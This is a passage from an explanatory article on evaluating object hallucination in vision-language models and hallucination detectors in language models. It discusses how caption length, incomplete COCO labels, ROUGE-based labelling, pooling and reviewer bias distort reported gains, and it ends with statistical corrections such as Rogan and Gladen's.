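Lowering the caption limit from 128 tokens to 64 cuts both CHAIR rates by more than 40%, although neither the model nor the images change. Invented objects tend to come late in a caption, so stopping early removes a larger share of them than of real objects. *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026) reports that hallucination rates rose with response length for every method it compared. Changing the prompt can also lower CHAIR. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026), rewording InstructBLIP's prompt reduced CHAIRₛ from 59.1% to 45.1%.

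A model can also score better by naming different objects. If it names four real objects per photograph and guesses a fifth from the setting, and half of these guesses are wrong, its CHAIRᵢ is 10%. If it replaces the guess with a common noun such as "person", which is right 90% of the time, CHAIRᵢ falls to 2%. If it guesses "chandelier" instead, CHAIR does not count the guess and the rate is zero.

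Sandhu and colleagues' own remedy could encourage the last kind of shift. They found 32 attention heads, small components of the network, that attend less to the image when LLaVA-1.5 invents an object. They trained these heads so that the model favors human COCO captions over its own hallucinated ones, and added a controller that makes object words less likely when the heads attend little to the image. The controller acts only on words from a COCO-based list, so it doesn't discourage the model from inventing objects outside that list, such as a chandelier.

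The remedy reduced CHAIRₛ from 37% to 23%, but captions shrank from 61 words to 30. Recall, the share of labelled objects that a caption mentions, fell from 78% to 70%. Sandhu and colleagues report these results and call the method conservative. When they compare both versions under equal token limits, the treated model still writes much less. With a limit of 128 tokens, its CHAIRₛ is 21.5% with 44 words per caption, compared with 51.3% with 84 words for the original.

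With a 128-token limit, the treated model writes captions about as long as the original model's at 64 tokens (44 words versus 50). Comparing these captions reduces the gap in CHAIRₛ from 30 points to 6.5. The gap in CHAIRᵢ is 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error. The match isn't perfect, since the 64-token limit cuts off many of the original model's captions. Still, length seems to account for most of the 30-point gap in CHAIRₛ.

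### What recall adds

Jeong, Choi and Yu (2026), in *ReWEIGH the Evidence*, report F1 alongside CHAIR because a model can reduce hallucination by saying less. Here F1 combines precision with recall. Their method, ReWEIGH, estimates from the model's internal representation of the image how strongly the picture supports each candidate word. It then lowers the scores of words with unusually little support. The last column below is a calculation from their figures that takes precision to be 100% minus CHAIRᵢ:

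| Model and method | CHAIRₛ | CHAIRᵢ | F1 | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, unmodified | 52.6% | 15.6% | 80.7% | 77% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with PAI | 42.4% | 13.5% | 75.6% | 67% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with ReWEIGH | 44.8% | 12.7% | 80.9% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, unmodified | 31.6% | 9.6% | 70.8% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL with OPERA | 20.2% | 7.0% | 63.8% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL with ReWEIGH | 25.4% | 7.5% | 71.8% | 59% |

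The older methods PAI and OPERA beat ReWEIGH on CHAIRₛ, but they mentioned about ten percentage points fewer of the labelled objects than the unmodified models did. OPERA's drop in coverage may be specific to COCO, since its coverage rose on a second benchmark. PAI also cut LLaVA-1.5's score on a general test of visual ability from 35 to 18.

Jeong and colleagues tested a version of ReWEIGH with no limit on how far it could lower a word's score. It had the lowest CHAIRₛ of any version, at 39.2%, but its captions were repetitive, and 29.7% of their object mentions were hallucinated, almost twice the unmodified model's rate. If they had reported only CHAIRₛ, this version would have looked like the best one.

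Papers increasingly report caption length as well. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that a better CHAIRₛ can be "bought by describing less". Its example is VTI, which reduced CHAIRₛ from 53% to 36% with captions 18% shorter but did not improve CHAIRᵢ over the original model. The paper's own method lowered both measures with captions 9% shorter. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still found an improvement when counting hallucinated mentions per 100 tokens, as did *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) after cutting all captions to 64 tokens.

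None of these checks corrects the labels, and recall depends on the same labels as CHAIR. If a remedy stops a model from mentioning an unlabelled cup that is in the picture, CHAIR improves and recall stays the same. Together, the two metrics therefore favour models that mention only the objects COCO's annotators labelled.

### Does teaching a model where things are help?

Some developers train models on grounding tasks, in which the model links words to regions of an image, for example by drawing a box around "the woman on the left". This training seems likely to make a model invent fewer objects, and the evidence that it does came mostly from yes-or-no tests such as POPE. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, checked whether the benefit extends to open-ended descriptions.

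They trained otherwise identical models with and without two grounding tasks, using three language models as the base. They scored captions with a version of CHAIR that matches words by meaning, and also reported recall, words per caption and objects per caption. They used photographs from COCO and Objects365, and rejected three other collections because the labels did not cover every object in each image.

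Grounding training had almost no effect on hallucination. For the models based on Vicuna, CHAIRᵢ was 3.7% without grounding tasks and 3.6% with both grounding tasks on COCO, and 12.4% and 12.6% on Objects365. Captions stayed about ten words long and recall changed little, so a change in caption detail wasn't hiding an improvement. FaithScore, which uses a separate model instead of object labels to check each claim against the image, also showed no clear benefit, so gaps in the labels are less likely to explain the result. The models were small and had relatively little training, and Geigle and colleagues say a benefit could still appear at a larger scale.

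They then made the models draw a box around each object they mentioned in a caption. The effect on hallucination was mixed, although they describe it as a slight reduction. CHAIRᵢ fell in all eight comparisons on Objects365, by up to 2.4 points. On COCO it rose in five of eight, and recall fell by 5 to 8 points. A model could also locate an object and still misname it, as when one drew a box around a rhinoceros and labelled it an elephant.

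### Random noise in place of a remedy

Contrastive decoding is a widely used remedy that needs no training. A model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a score. Contrastive decoding calculates these scores twice, once normally and once with a handicap that should make the model hallucinate more. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, while self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative parts of it. A third version, ICD, adds a misleading instruction. The usual formula is:

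new score = normal score + (normal score − handicapped score)

Suppose "vase" scores 5 with the clear image and 2 with the noisy one. The model's evidence for the vase comes from the image, and its new score is 8. If "fork" scores 5 both times, the model may be guessing from the kitchen setting, and its score stays at 5. A second rule, the plausibility constraint, discards tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one.

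Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested in July whether the contrast is what lowers CHAIR. They compared VCD and SID with ordinary random sampling, with sampling under the plausibility constraint alone, and with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The table shows CHAIRₛ on 500 COCO images:

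| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Plausibility constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. The constraint alone, which pushes sampling towards greedy decoding, beat VCD on all three and SID on two. A paper that compared contrastive decoding only with random sampling could therefore report an improvement when a simpler setting would have done better.

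Bendre and colleagues also replaced the bracketed difference in the formula with random numbers that had the same average and spread. (Presumably each candidate token got its own number, since adding the same number to every score would change nothing.) On LLaVA-1.5, replacing VCD's adjustment with noise gave a CHAIRₛ of 51.4%, compared with 57.2% for VCD. Replacing SID's adjustment gave 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for SID. The noise did at least as well as the original adjustments, even though it contained no information about the photograph. They ran this test on only one model and two of the three contrastive methods.

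### How much do their labels matter?

Bendre and colleagues also checked which words VCD's adjustment favours. In LLaVA-1.5's captions, it had raised the scores of 66.5% of the hallucinated object words and 61.1% of the real ones, although it is meant to favour the real ones. But they labelled words "real" or "hallucinated" using the same COCO annotations that CHAIR uses, so any gaps in the annotations affect both tests.

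Missing labels probably don't explain this result. Suppose a quarter of the words labelled as hallucinations named objects that were actually in the image, about the share that Augustin and colleagues found among PaliGemma's false positives on POPE. If VCD raised the scores of these mislabelled words as often as those of words for labelled objects, it raised the scores of 68% of the real hallucinations. Even if it raised the scores of all the mislabelled words, it still raised the scores of 55% of the real hallucinations.

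The evidence on SID is less clear. Random noise matched its CHAIR score, but in all three models SID raised the scores of real words more often than those of hallucinated words, by 3 to 10 points. Bendre and colleagues' conclusion that the adjustment carries no signal about hallucination is therefore too strong for SID.

The labels matter more for the comparison of CHAIR scores. Bendre and colleagues argue that CHAIR's limitations don't affect this comparison because they scored every method the same way. That is true only if CHAIR wrongly counts real objects as hallucinations at the same rate for every method. Contrastive decoding favours words that depend on the image, so it might lead a model to mention more of the small objects that annotators overlooked, which would raise this rate. The experiment is good evidence that the contrast did not produce the CHAIR gains, but weaker evidence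 that contrast has no effect on how often a model is wrong.

Evidence against VCD also comes from a test that doesn't use COCO's object list. Jeong and colleagues ran MMHal-Bench, which grades answers to 96 open-ended questions about images. Across four models, their percentages imply that 178 of 384 answers contained a hallucination with VCD, compared with 147 with greedy decoding.

### Detectors that learn the wrong lesson

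Other researchers try to detect hallucinations instead of preventing them. Many detectors work without a reference by looking for signs of uncertainty, such as a model giving different answers when asked the same question ten times. Testing a detector does require a reference, because someone has to label each answer right or wrong. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

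Many papers label answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with the stored answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how changing these labels affects hallucination detectors. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from three common datasets. The researchers then labelled every answer twice, once by ROUGE-L, counting scores below 0.3 as wrong, and once by GPT-4o-mini's judgement.

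Three people judged 200 of Mistral's answers to test which labels were better. They found that 40% of the answers ROUGE labelled hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those the model judge labelled hallucinations. The sample deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE would probably do better on typical answers. Refusals counted as hallucinations throughout, so a detector got credit for flagging answers in which the model admitted it did not know.

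The table gives the average AUROC of four detectors. Perplexity measures how improbable a model's words were under its own predictions, and semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of repeated answers vary. Eigenscore and effective rank measure how widely answers are spread in the model's internal representations.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge's labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge's labels |
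|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

With ROUGE labels, effective rank came first on Llama and Eigenscore came first on Mistral. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy came first on both. In the paper's most quoted result, perplexity's score on one set of Mistral's answers fell 45.9%, from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is relative to the lower score, and relative to the original score the drop is 31%. But since 0.5 is chance, perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

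The differences shrank when the models first received five sample answers, which led them to write in the style of the answer key. Kamalloo and colleagues had found that sample answers had the same effect on exact-match scores.

### Why long answers fail

*The Illusion of Progress* found that answers longer than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were true. This follows from the formula:

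ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words in order ÷ (words in the answer + words in the stored answer)

An answer can't share more words than the stored answer has, so a short key limits how long an answer can be and still pass:

| Words in the stored answer | Longest answer that can reach 0.3 | Longest answer that can reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 words | 3 words |
| 3 | 17 words | 9 words |
| 5 | 28 words | 15 words |
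| 18 | 102 words | 54 words |

A 100-word answer can pass only if the stored answer has at least 18 words, but most stored answers to factual questions are only a few words long.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, use the stricter threshold, labeling an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L is below 0.5. Their detector leads the next best by only 0.002 to 0.003 on average for each of three models. *The Illusion of Progress* used a version of the same measure, whose score fell by more than 0.12 after the switch to the judge's labels.

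### When the detector and the labels share a bias

Wrong labels don't always change which detector looks best. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, distinguish two cases. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with a detector's scores, they don't favour any detector. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled wrong that are actually right, and *b* the share of those labelled right that are actually wrong. Then:

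measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − *a* − *b*)

Random label errors move every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the detectors keep their order. Similarly, if labels have the same error rates for two models, the errors shrink the gap between the models' hallucination rates. The order of detectors can change if the labels and a detector's scores both depend on the same irrelevant feature, such as answer length.

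Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and half of each are long. ROUGE labels all the long answers wrong, and the short ones correctly:

| | Labelled right | Labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 50 | 50 |
| Long answers | 0 | 100 |

A detector that only measures length is no better than chance here, with a true AUROC of 0.5, but it scores 0.83 on these labels. A detector that ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.8 scores only 0.70, because a third of the answers labelled wrong are right.

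Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods on four models and four question sets, with seven ways of labelling answers. Simple length counts did about as well as established detectors when the labels came from word overlap, but ranked last when a language model judged the answers. The model judges also agreed most closely with human judgments on 450 answers.

Length can be a real sign of error, though. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the average length of repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.72 with the judge's labels, slightly below semantic entropy at 0.73 to 0.77. Wrong answers really were longer in that experiment, so a detector that tracks length isn't necessarily exploiting a flaw in the labels. Santilli and colleagues found length much less useful, possibly because they used different models and prompts.

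### A second judge with the same answer key

A May 2026 study, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, found more stable results when comparing 46 detectors on three models and four tasks. A language model judged the answers for the three HalluLens tasks, and the researchers repeated the comparison with a different judge. The judges largely agreed on short questions and questions about things that don't exist. On long answers, the second judge found fewer hallucinations but ranked the answers similarly, so the comparison of detectors barely changed.

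This is good evidence that the results do not depend on one judge's quirks, but it does not show that the reference is right. On the factual tasks, both judges used the same stored answers or Wikipedia passages, so they would share any errors that came from those. Changing the reference, by correcting the stored answers or consulting other sources, can change some labels even if the judge stays the same. The questions about nonexistent things avoid this problem because the researchers know the things are invented. *The Illusion of Progress* also changed the grader but kept the answer key.

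The May study also found that the ranking of detectors changed far more between tasks than between models. For a given model, rankings on different tasks had a Kendall's tau of only about 0.1, close to no agreement. The tasks differ in their references, questions and definitions of a hallucination, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. In one task, which used human labels for answers based on supplied documents, the share of Llama-2-13B's answers with a hallucination rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest. Answer length was the best detector for that model, with an AUROC of 0.75, but within each fifth it was barely better than guessing.

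### Deliberately worse labels

By contrast, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) made good labels worse. Its benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers that three models wrote from supplied documents. Up to six people labelled each answer, and the researchers combined their votes because individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, even after training.

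They measured five detectors with the combined human labels and then with four worse sets. The first detector checks whether Claude gives consistent answers, and the next three ask Claude directly whether an answer agrees with the documents. The fifth is a small model trained on labelled examples. The table gives their F1 scores for finding hallucinations with three of the worse sets:

| Labels used for testing | Consistency check | Claude as judge | Judge with examples | Judge with optimised prompt | Trained model |
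|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined human labels | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.663 |
| 15% flipped at random | 0.611 | 0.609 | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.620 |
| 15% replaced with dissenting annotators' labels | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Labels from a language model | 0.763 | – | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.708 |

Random errors lowered every score and moved the trained model from last place to first, although the gaps were tiny. Labels from dissenting annotators hardly changed the results. Chen and colleagues suggest that these errors fall on hard cases, where the detectors make mistakes in both directions anyway.

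The labels from a language model were wrong about a quarter of the time, but using them instead of the human labels raised the F1 of the judge with examples from 0.692 to 0.929. The labelling model and the judges seem to have worked from much the same instructions, so they would make many of the same mistakes. Santilli and colleagues describe the same kind of shared bias, but in their case the cause is length. The missing score is probably that of the judge that produced the labels. A developer with only the machine-made labels would have concluded that adding examples put the judge far ahead of the trained model, 0.929 against 0.708, although the difference was 0.03 with the human labels.

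Wrong labels in training did less damage. The trained model's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, and scores for the judges given only a few examples hardly changed. According to the paper's introduction, systematic errors do the most harm, but in these results they were no worse than random ones.

TRIVIA+ also offers some evidence about ROUGE. To find likely hallucinations, Chen and colleagues chose questions where one large model's answers scored below 0.1 on ROUGE. The 0.3 rule would label all of those answers hallucinations. People found hallucinations in only 35% of the dataset's answers, though that figure also covers two other models' answers to the same questions.

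### Which gains have held up?

The CHAIR gains of VCD and SID over random sampling are artefacts, because greedy decoding or random noise does as well or better. VTI's lower CHAIRₛ is also an artefact, because its captions were shorter and its hallucination rate per object did not improve. Much of the apparent ability of Eigenscore, effective rank and, on Mistral, perplexity to detect hallucinations came from labelling answers with ROUGE.

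Semantic entropy kept most of its score when a model judge replaced ROUGE, but that experiment left the stored answers uncorrected. ReWEIGH has some support from a second reference. On MMHal-Bench, it reduced the number of answers containing a hallucination from 147 to 137 of 384, and one model accounted for six of the ten fewer. This improvement is much smaller than the 10% to 21% drop in CHAIRᵢ that Jeong and colleagues report, and with so few questions it could be due to chance.

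Most recent gains in image description belong to a third group. The methods in *Rethinking Visual Neglect*, *Dynamic Alignment Compensation* and *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification* do better on CHAIR even after some allowance for caption length, but those results rely on COCO's labels. If a method mainly suppresses mentions of small or half-hidden objects, some of those mentions will have been correct. Finding out how many would require checking the photographs.

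## Which evaluation procedures repair the reference?

Rechecking photographs or sources costs money, so most evaluations repair only part of the reference. The cheapest repair is to label some items "ambiguous" and leave them out of the score, as RePOPE does. This removes errors on items where people disagree about the right answer, without anyone having to settle the disagreement. Items with a plainly wrong label stay in. The exclusions can also favour one model if researchers choose them after seeing the answers.

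*LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019), a collection of photographs labelled with over a thousand categories, uses a narrower exclusion. In about 9% of cases, annotators had not outlined every example of a category in an image, often because there was a crowd of them. LVIS doesn't count extra examples a detector reports in these cases as errors, but it still penalises the detector for missing the labelled ones.

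Accepting several answers takes a little more work, because someone has to list them. LVIS treats synonyms as one category, so a detector that reports a rucksack isn't marked wrong just because the label is "backpack". This removes false alarms caused by wording. It doesn't help if every listed answer is wrong, and a list that is too broad creates misses by accepting false answers.

The next step is to have people review the flagged statements. In the earlier example of 10,000 statements, careful review clears the 475 false alarms and lowers the measured rate from 8.75% to 4%. That is below the true rate of 5%, because the evaluation never flagged 100 of the 500 false statements. Finding those means reading the 9,125 unflagged statements, of which about one in 91 is false. Most evaluations have the budget to check only a sample, such as the 100 accepted claims that an internist read in the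 cardiology audit.

Full relabelling costs the most, but the repaired reference can also be used to evaluate later models. When Penquitt and colleagues relabelled COCO, annotators marked possible objects in three rounds and drew a box around each one, and at least 11 people then voted on what it was. In a check of 600 images, experts estimated that the share of visible objects without a label had fallen from 13.1% to 6.1%. The relabelling produced 40% more boxes, which would imply that the original labels lacked about 29% of the objects, so the experts must have counted differently. The rate of wrong class labels was 3.9% before relabelling and 4.4% after, a difference that chance could explain.

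Relabelling can also change what a test measures. On KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, the new labels cover regions that the original scheme excluded from evaluation. RT-DETR, a detector trained on the original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 on the main accuracy measure. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and ranked first. On COCO, the ranking of the detectors hardly changed.

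### Judging the labels as if they were a system

In post-hoc verification, people judge whether a model's output is right, instead of writing labels before any model runs. Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021), in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, tried this on entity linking, in which a program finds names in a text and links each one to a Wikipedia page. The usual test accepts only links that exactly match the ones people made beforehand. For example, if a text mentions "Berlin police" and the stored label links "Berlin" to the city, a program that links the whole phrase to the police force gets no credit, though most readers would accept its link.

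Ding and colleagues tested two programs, E2E and REL, on eight datasets and treated the human labels as the output of a third system. Paid workers saw a passage with one system's links highlighted and could accept, replace or remove each link. The workers judged 167,432 links for $6,520, or about four cents each.

Workers accepted the programs' links much more often than the exact-match scores suggested, and often at a higher rate than the human labels. Depending on the dataset, the human labels lacked between 10% and 70% of the links that workers accepted. The ACE2004 dataset's labels were accurate but very incomplete. Workers accepted 96.4% of them, the highest share for any dataset, but the labels lacked nearly 65% of the accepted links. A closed-world test would count the missing links as errors.

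The workers could not add links, so a name that the labels and both programs had missed was never counted. Only one worker judged each document for each system, and a single approval was enough for a link to count as true.

### Do reviewers accept whatever they see?

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to accept the option they are shown. This would raise the acceptance rates of all three systems, so the comparison between the programs and the labels is more reliable than the rates themselves. The comparison could still be biased, because one system's errors may look more plausible than another's.

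Accepting links too easily also makes the labels look less complete than they are. Suppose a text contains 100 names and the labels cover 90 of them. The programs link all 100 correctly but add 20 wrong links, and workers accept all the correct links and half the wrong ones. The labels lack 20 of the 110 accepted links, so they appear to be missing 18% of the links instead of 10%.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review figures on company emissions that supposedly came from an AI, with errors planted among them. Reviewers caught 82% of the mistyped figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or type of emission. They caught only 31% of the figures that didn't fit the definitions in the instructions.

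Some reviewers had to correct every figure they rejected. They rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer right ones than the other reviewers, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate reviewers had no clear effect. Reviewers with favourable views of AI missed more errors.

Planted errors are informative only if they resemble real ones. Ding and colleagues included a control task with three known answers among each worker's 20 tasks, and kept only the work of people who passed. That screens out people who click without reading, but it may not show whether those who passed would notice a link to the wrong person with the same name.

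A reviewer who makes many changes may still be relying on the model's suggestions. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators adjusted the start or end of 65% of the video segments that a model had suggested, but deleted none.

Hiding which system made a statement keeps reviewers from favouring one system, but they may still accept too much from all of them. Comparing them with reviewers who see no suggestion measures this tendency. When Penquitt and colleagues made this comparison for kitchen objects in COCO, showing a suggested class raised that class's average share of the votes by 16.8 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced this excess to 7.2 points. The researchers found no such effect on KITTI, where the classes are probably easier to tell apart.

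### Pooling what many systems return

Researchers who test search engines have dealt with incomplete references for decades. They need to know which documents are relevant to each query, but nobody can read half a million documents for each of 50 queries. TREC, a series of evaluation workshops that began in 1992, uses a method called pooling. The organisers merge the top results from many systems, often the first 100 from each, and people judge every document in this pool. Any document outside the pool counts as irrelevant, which is a closed-world assumption. For the TREC-8 collection of 1999, people judged 86,830 query-document pairs, about 0.3% of all possible pairs.

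The same method works for hallucination. Reviewers can pool the statements that several models make about the same photographs, judge each distinct statement once, and apply that judgement to every model that made it. The method is harder to use when someone tests a new model against the old judgements.

Suppose reviewers have judged every object that models A and B named in a set of photographs. Model A named 50 objects and invented six of them, a rate of 12%. A new model, C, also names 50 objects. The pool already contains 32 of them, and two of those are false. Nobody has judged the other 18, of which 15 are really in the photographs and three are not:

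| Treatment of C's 18 unjudged objects | C's apparent hallucinations | C's rate | A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as false | 20 of 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Ignore them | 2 of 32 | 6% | 12% |
| Have reviewers judge them | 5 of 50 | 10% | 12% |

Model C is slightly more accurate than model A, but it looks more than three times worse until reviewers judge its own output.

Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, estimated the size of this penalty at TREC. For each system, he removed the relevant documents that only that system had contributed and scored it again. According to Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, scores changed by an average of 0.5% in one collection and 2.2% in another. Zobel concluded that comparisons between systems were reliable, even though many relevant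 documents had probably never been found. Comparisons can be reliable despite these gaps if the missing documents are spread fairly evenly across systems, and a TREC summary of his study reports that they were.

Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested the TREC-8 judgements on three neural search systems that nobody could have built in 1999. Assessors judged 3,842 more documents, mostly returned by the neural systems or by older systems left out of the first pool, without knowing which system had returned each one. They found only 158 relevant documents. Adding these judgements left the ranking of 134 sets of results almost unchanged, with a Kendall's tau above 0.99.

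But Buckley and colleagues found a system that would have lost 23% of its score if it had been left out of the pool for a 2005 collection. It chose its search terms from documents that people had judged relevant in an older collection. Most other systems favoured documents containing the query's title words. The new collection had about twice as many documents, and the ones with title words filled the pool. Buckley and colleagues also point out that Zobel's test can't detect a bias that all the pooled systems share.

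TREC-8 had a deep pool from varied systems, including some in which people refined the searches. A pool of captions from a few similar models is much less varied, so a new model that detects small objects could receive a large penalty.

Judging each new system's output as it arrives avoids the penalty. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026), leaving one family of search models out of the pool at a time put 19 pairs of models in the wrong order across three datasets. Judging the missing documents necessarily corrected all 19, because the full pool defined the right order. The errors still show that skipping this step can misrank models. A fourth dataset had no errors, because its systems returned many of the same documents.

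Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed ignoring unjudged documents instead. Their measure, bpref, gives each relevant document a score based on how many irrelevant ones rank above it:

score = 1 − (judged irrelevant documents ranked above it ÷ *R*)

Here *R* is the number of documents known to be relevant, and bpref counts only the first *R* documents in the ranking that were judged irrelevant. A relevant document that the system doesn't return scores zero, and bpref is the average score of all *R* relevant documents. Suppose there are two relevant documents, and a system returns, in order, a relevant document, an unjudged one, an irrelevant one and the other relevant one. The relevant documents score 1 and 0.5, so bpref is 0.75. Adding more unjudged documents to the list would not change bpref.

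When Buckley and Voorhees deleted judgements at random, ranking by bpref left systems in nearly the same order (a tau above 0.9) until about half the judgements were gone in the noisiest collection and about three quarters were gone in TREC-8. The usual measures deteriorated sooner. However, random deletion affects all systems alike, whereas the gaps in a pool mainly affect systems that did not contribute to it. They warn that a novel system might return more irrelevant documents from outside the pool, which bpref would not count.

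Model C shows the same problem. If it had invented nine of its 18 unjudged objects instead of three, its true rate would have been 22%, but ignoring the unjudged objects would still have given a rate of 6%.

### Absences that someone has checked

Pooling checks whether statements that models have already made are true. Gupta and colleagues wanted a reference that would also work for future detectors, but checking over a thousand categories in each of 164,000 images was impractical. Instead, they kept two sets of images for each category: one in which annotators found the category and tried to outline every example, and one in which they confirmed that it was absent.

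To confirm that a category is absent from an image, up to five people say whether it appears, and a single "yes" rules the image out. If each person overlooked a small object 30% of the time, independently of the others, all five would overlook it only about 0.2% of the time. People tend to overlook the same things, so the actual error rate is probably higher.

LVIS scores a detector on a category only in these two sets. If a detector reports a chandelier in an image that nobody has checked for chandeliers, its score doesn't change. Gupta and colleagues keep the sets for the test images secret so that developers can't make a detector cautious only where its detections are scored. Three detectors trained on COCO scored almost the same with these sparser labels as with COCO's own. One scored 38.8 with LVIS labels and 38.2 with COCO's.

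Scoring free descriptions this way is harder. Each set of confirmed absences covers only about 1% of the images, so if a model invents a chandelier in a random photograph, the error has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of being counted. Mentions of real objects from rare categories are counted much more often, because annotators looked through every image for objects to label. The share of counted mentions that are false would therefore be far below the model's hallucination rate. The sets are better suited to yes-or-no questions, which can be limited to images where someone has confirmed the absence, as in DASH-B.

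### When only some statements get a second look

If reviewers check only the flagged statements and make no mistakes, the measured rate becomes *h*(1 − *m*), which is never higher than the true rate *h*. It is a useful minimum for one model, but it can put two models in the wrong order if their miss rates differ:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate *h* | 4% | 5% |
| Miss rate *m* | 10% | 40% |
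| Rate after review of flagged statements | 3.6% | 3.0% |

Model B might have the higher miss rate because it tends to invent objects outside the evaluation's list of categories, which nobody reviews.

Reviewing only one model's flags is worse. Take two identical models with a true rate of 5% and a measured rate of 8.75%. Reviewing the first model's flags lowers its measured rate to 4%, while the second stays at 8.75%. A developer can easily do this by investigating only its own model's failures. Adding the corrections to the reference helps a competitor's model only where it made the same statements.

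Labels can also favour a model if annotators saw its suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes in recorded community conversations. Some saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama, which they often adopted. The language models scored significantly higher when tested against this group's labels than against labels that people had made unaided. Themes are a matter of interpretation, so the effect may be smaller when people label objects in a photograph.

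Medical researchers make a similar mistake in discrepant resolution, where they compare a new test with an imperfect standard and retest only the patients on whom the two disagree. A retest can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but nobody rechecks the agreements, so errors that the test and the standard share stay hidden. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says that researchers typically advise against the practice because it produces biased estimates. The US FDA's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives special attention to its problems. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a related error, checking positive results against a better standard than negative ones, makes a test look better both at finding disease and at ruling it out.

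### Comparing two models

A fair comparison of two models could go as follows:

1. Before seeing any results, decide what counts as a hallucination, how to treat ambiguous and unsupported statements, and how long responses may be.
2. Give both models the same prompts, and extract statements from their responses in the same way.
3. Merge the statements so that each distinct one needs judging only once, remove the models' names and shuffle the list. Add some statements already known to be true or false, including false ones that are hard to spot.
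4. Have at least two people judge each statement against the photograph or original source. Don't show them the old label or the automatic grader's verdict, and make rejecting a statement no more work than accepting it.
5. If there are too many statements to judge, sample flagged and unflagged ones, using the same sampling rates for both models.
6. Score both models with the new judgements and report how many statements remain undecided for each. Check whether the order would change if one model's undecided statements were all true and the other's all false.
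7. Before adding a third model to the ranking, judge the statements that only it makes.

If two models each describe 500 photographs and name 20 objects in each, reviewers have at most 20,000 statements to judge. Judging each statement twice would cost about $1,600 at the price Ding and colleagues paid in 2021. Careful reviewers would probably cost more, but merging duplicate statements would leave fewer to judge.

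## Can statistics recover the true rate from a faulty reference?

When there are too many statements to review, people can check a random sample against the photographs or original sources and use the results to correct the rate for the rest. The best-known correction comes from medicine. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many are ill, and gave the adjustment. It takes the formula for the observed rate, *f* + *h*(1 − *f* − *m*), and solves it for *h*:

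true rate = (observed rate − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f* − *m*)

Subtracting *f* removes the score that false alarms would produce even if the true rate were zero. Dividing by 1 − *f* − *m* restores the differences between scores that the evaluation's errors had shrunk.

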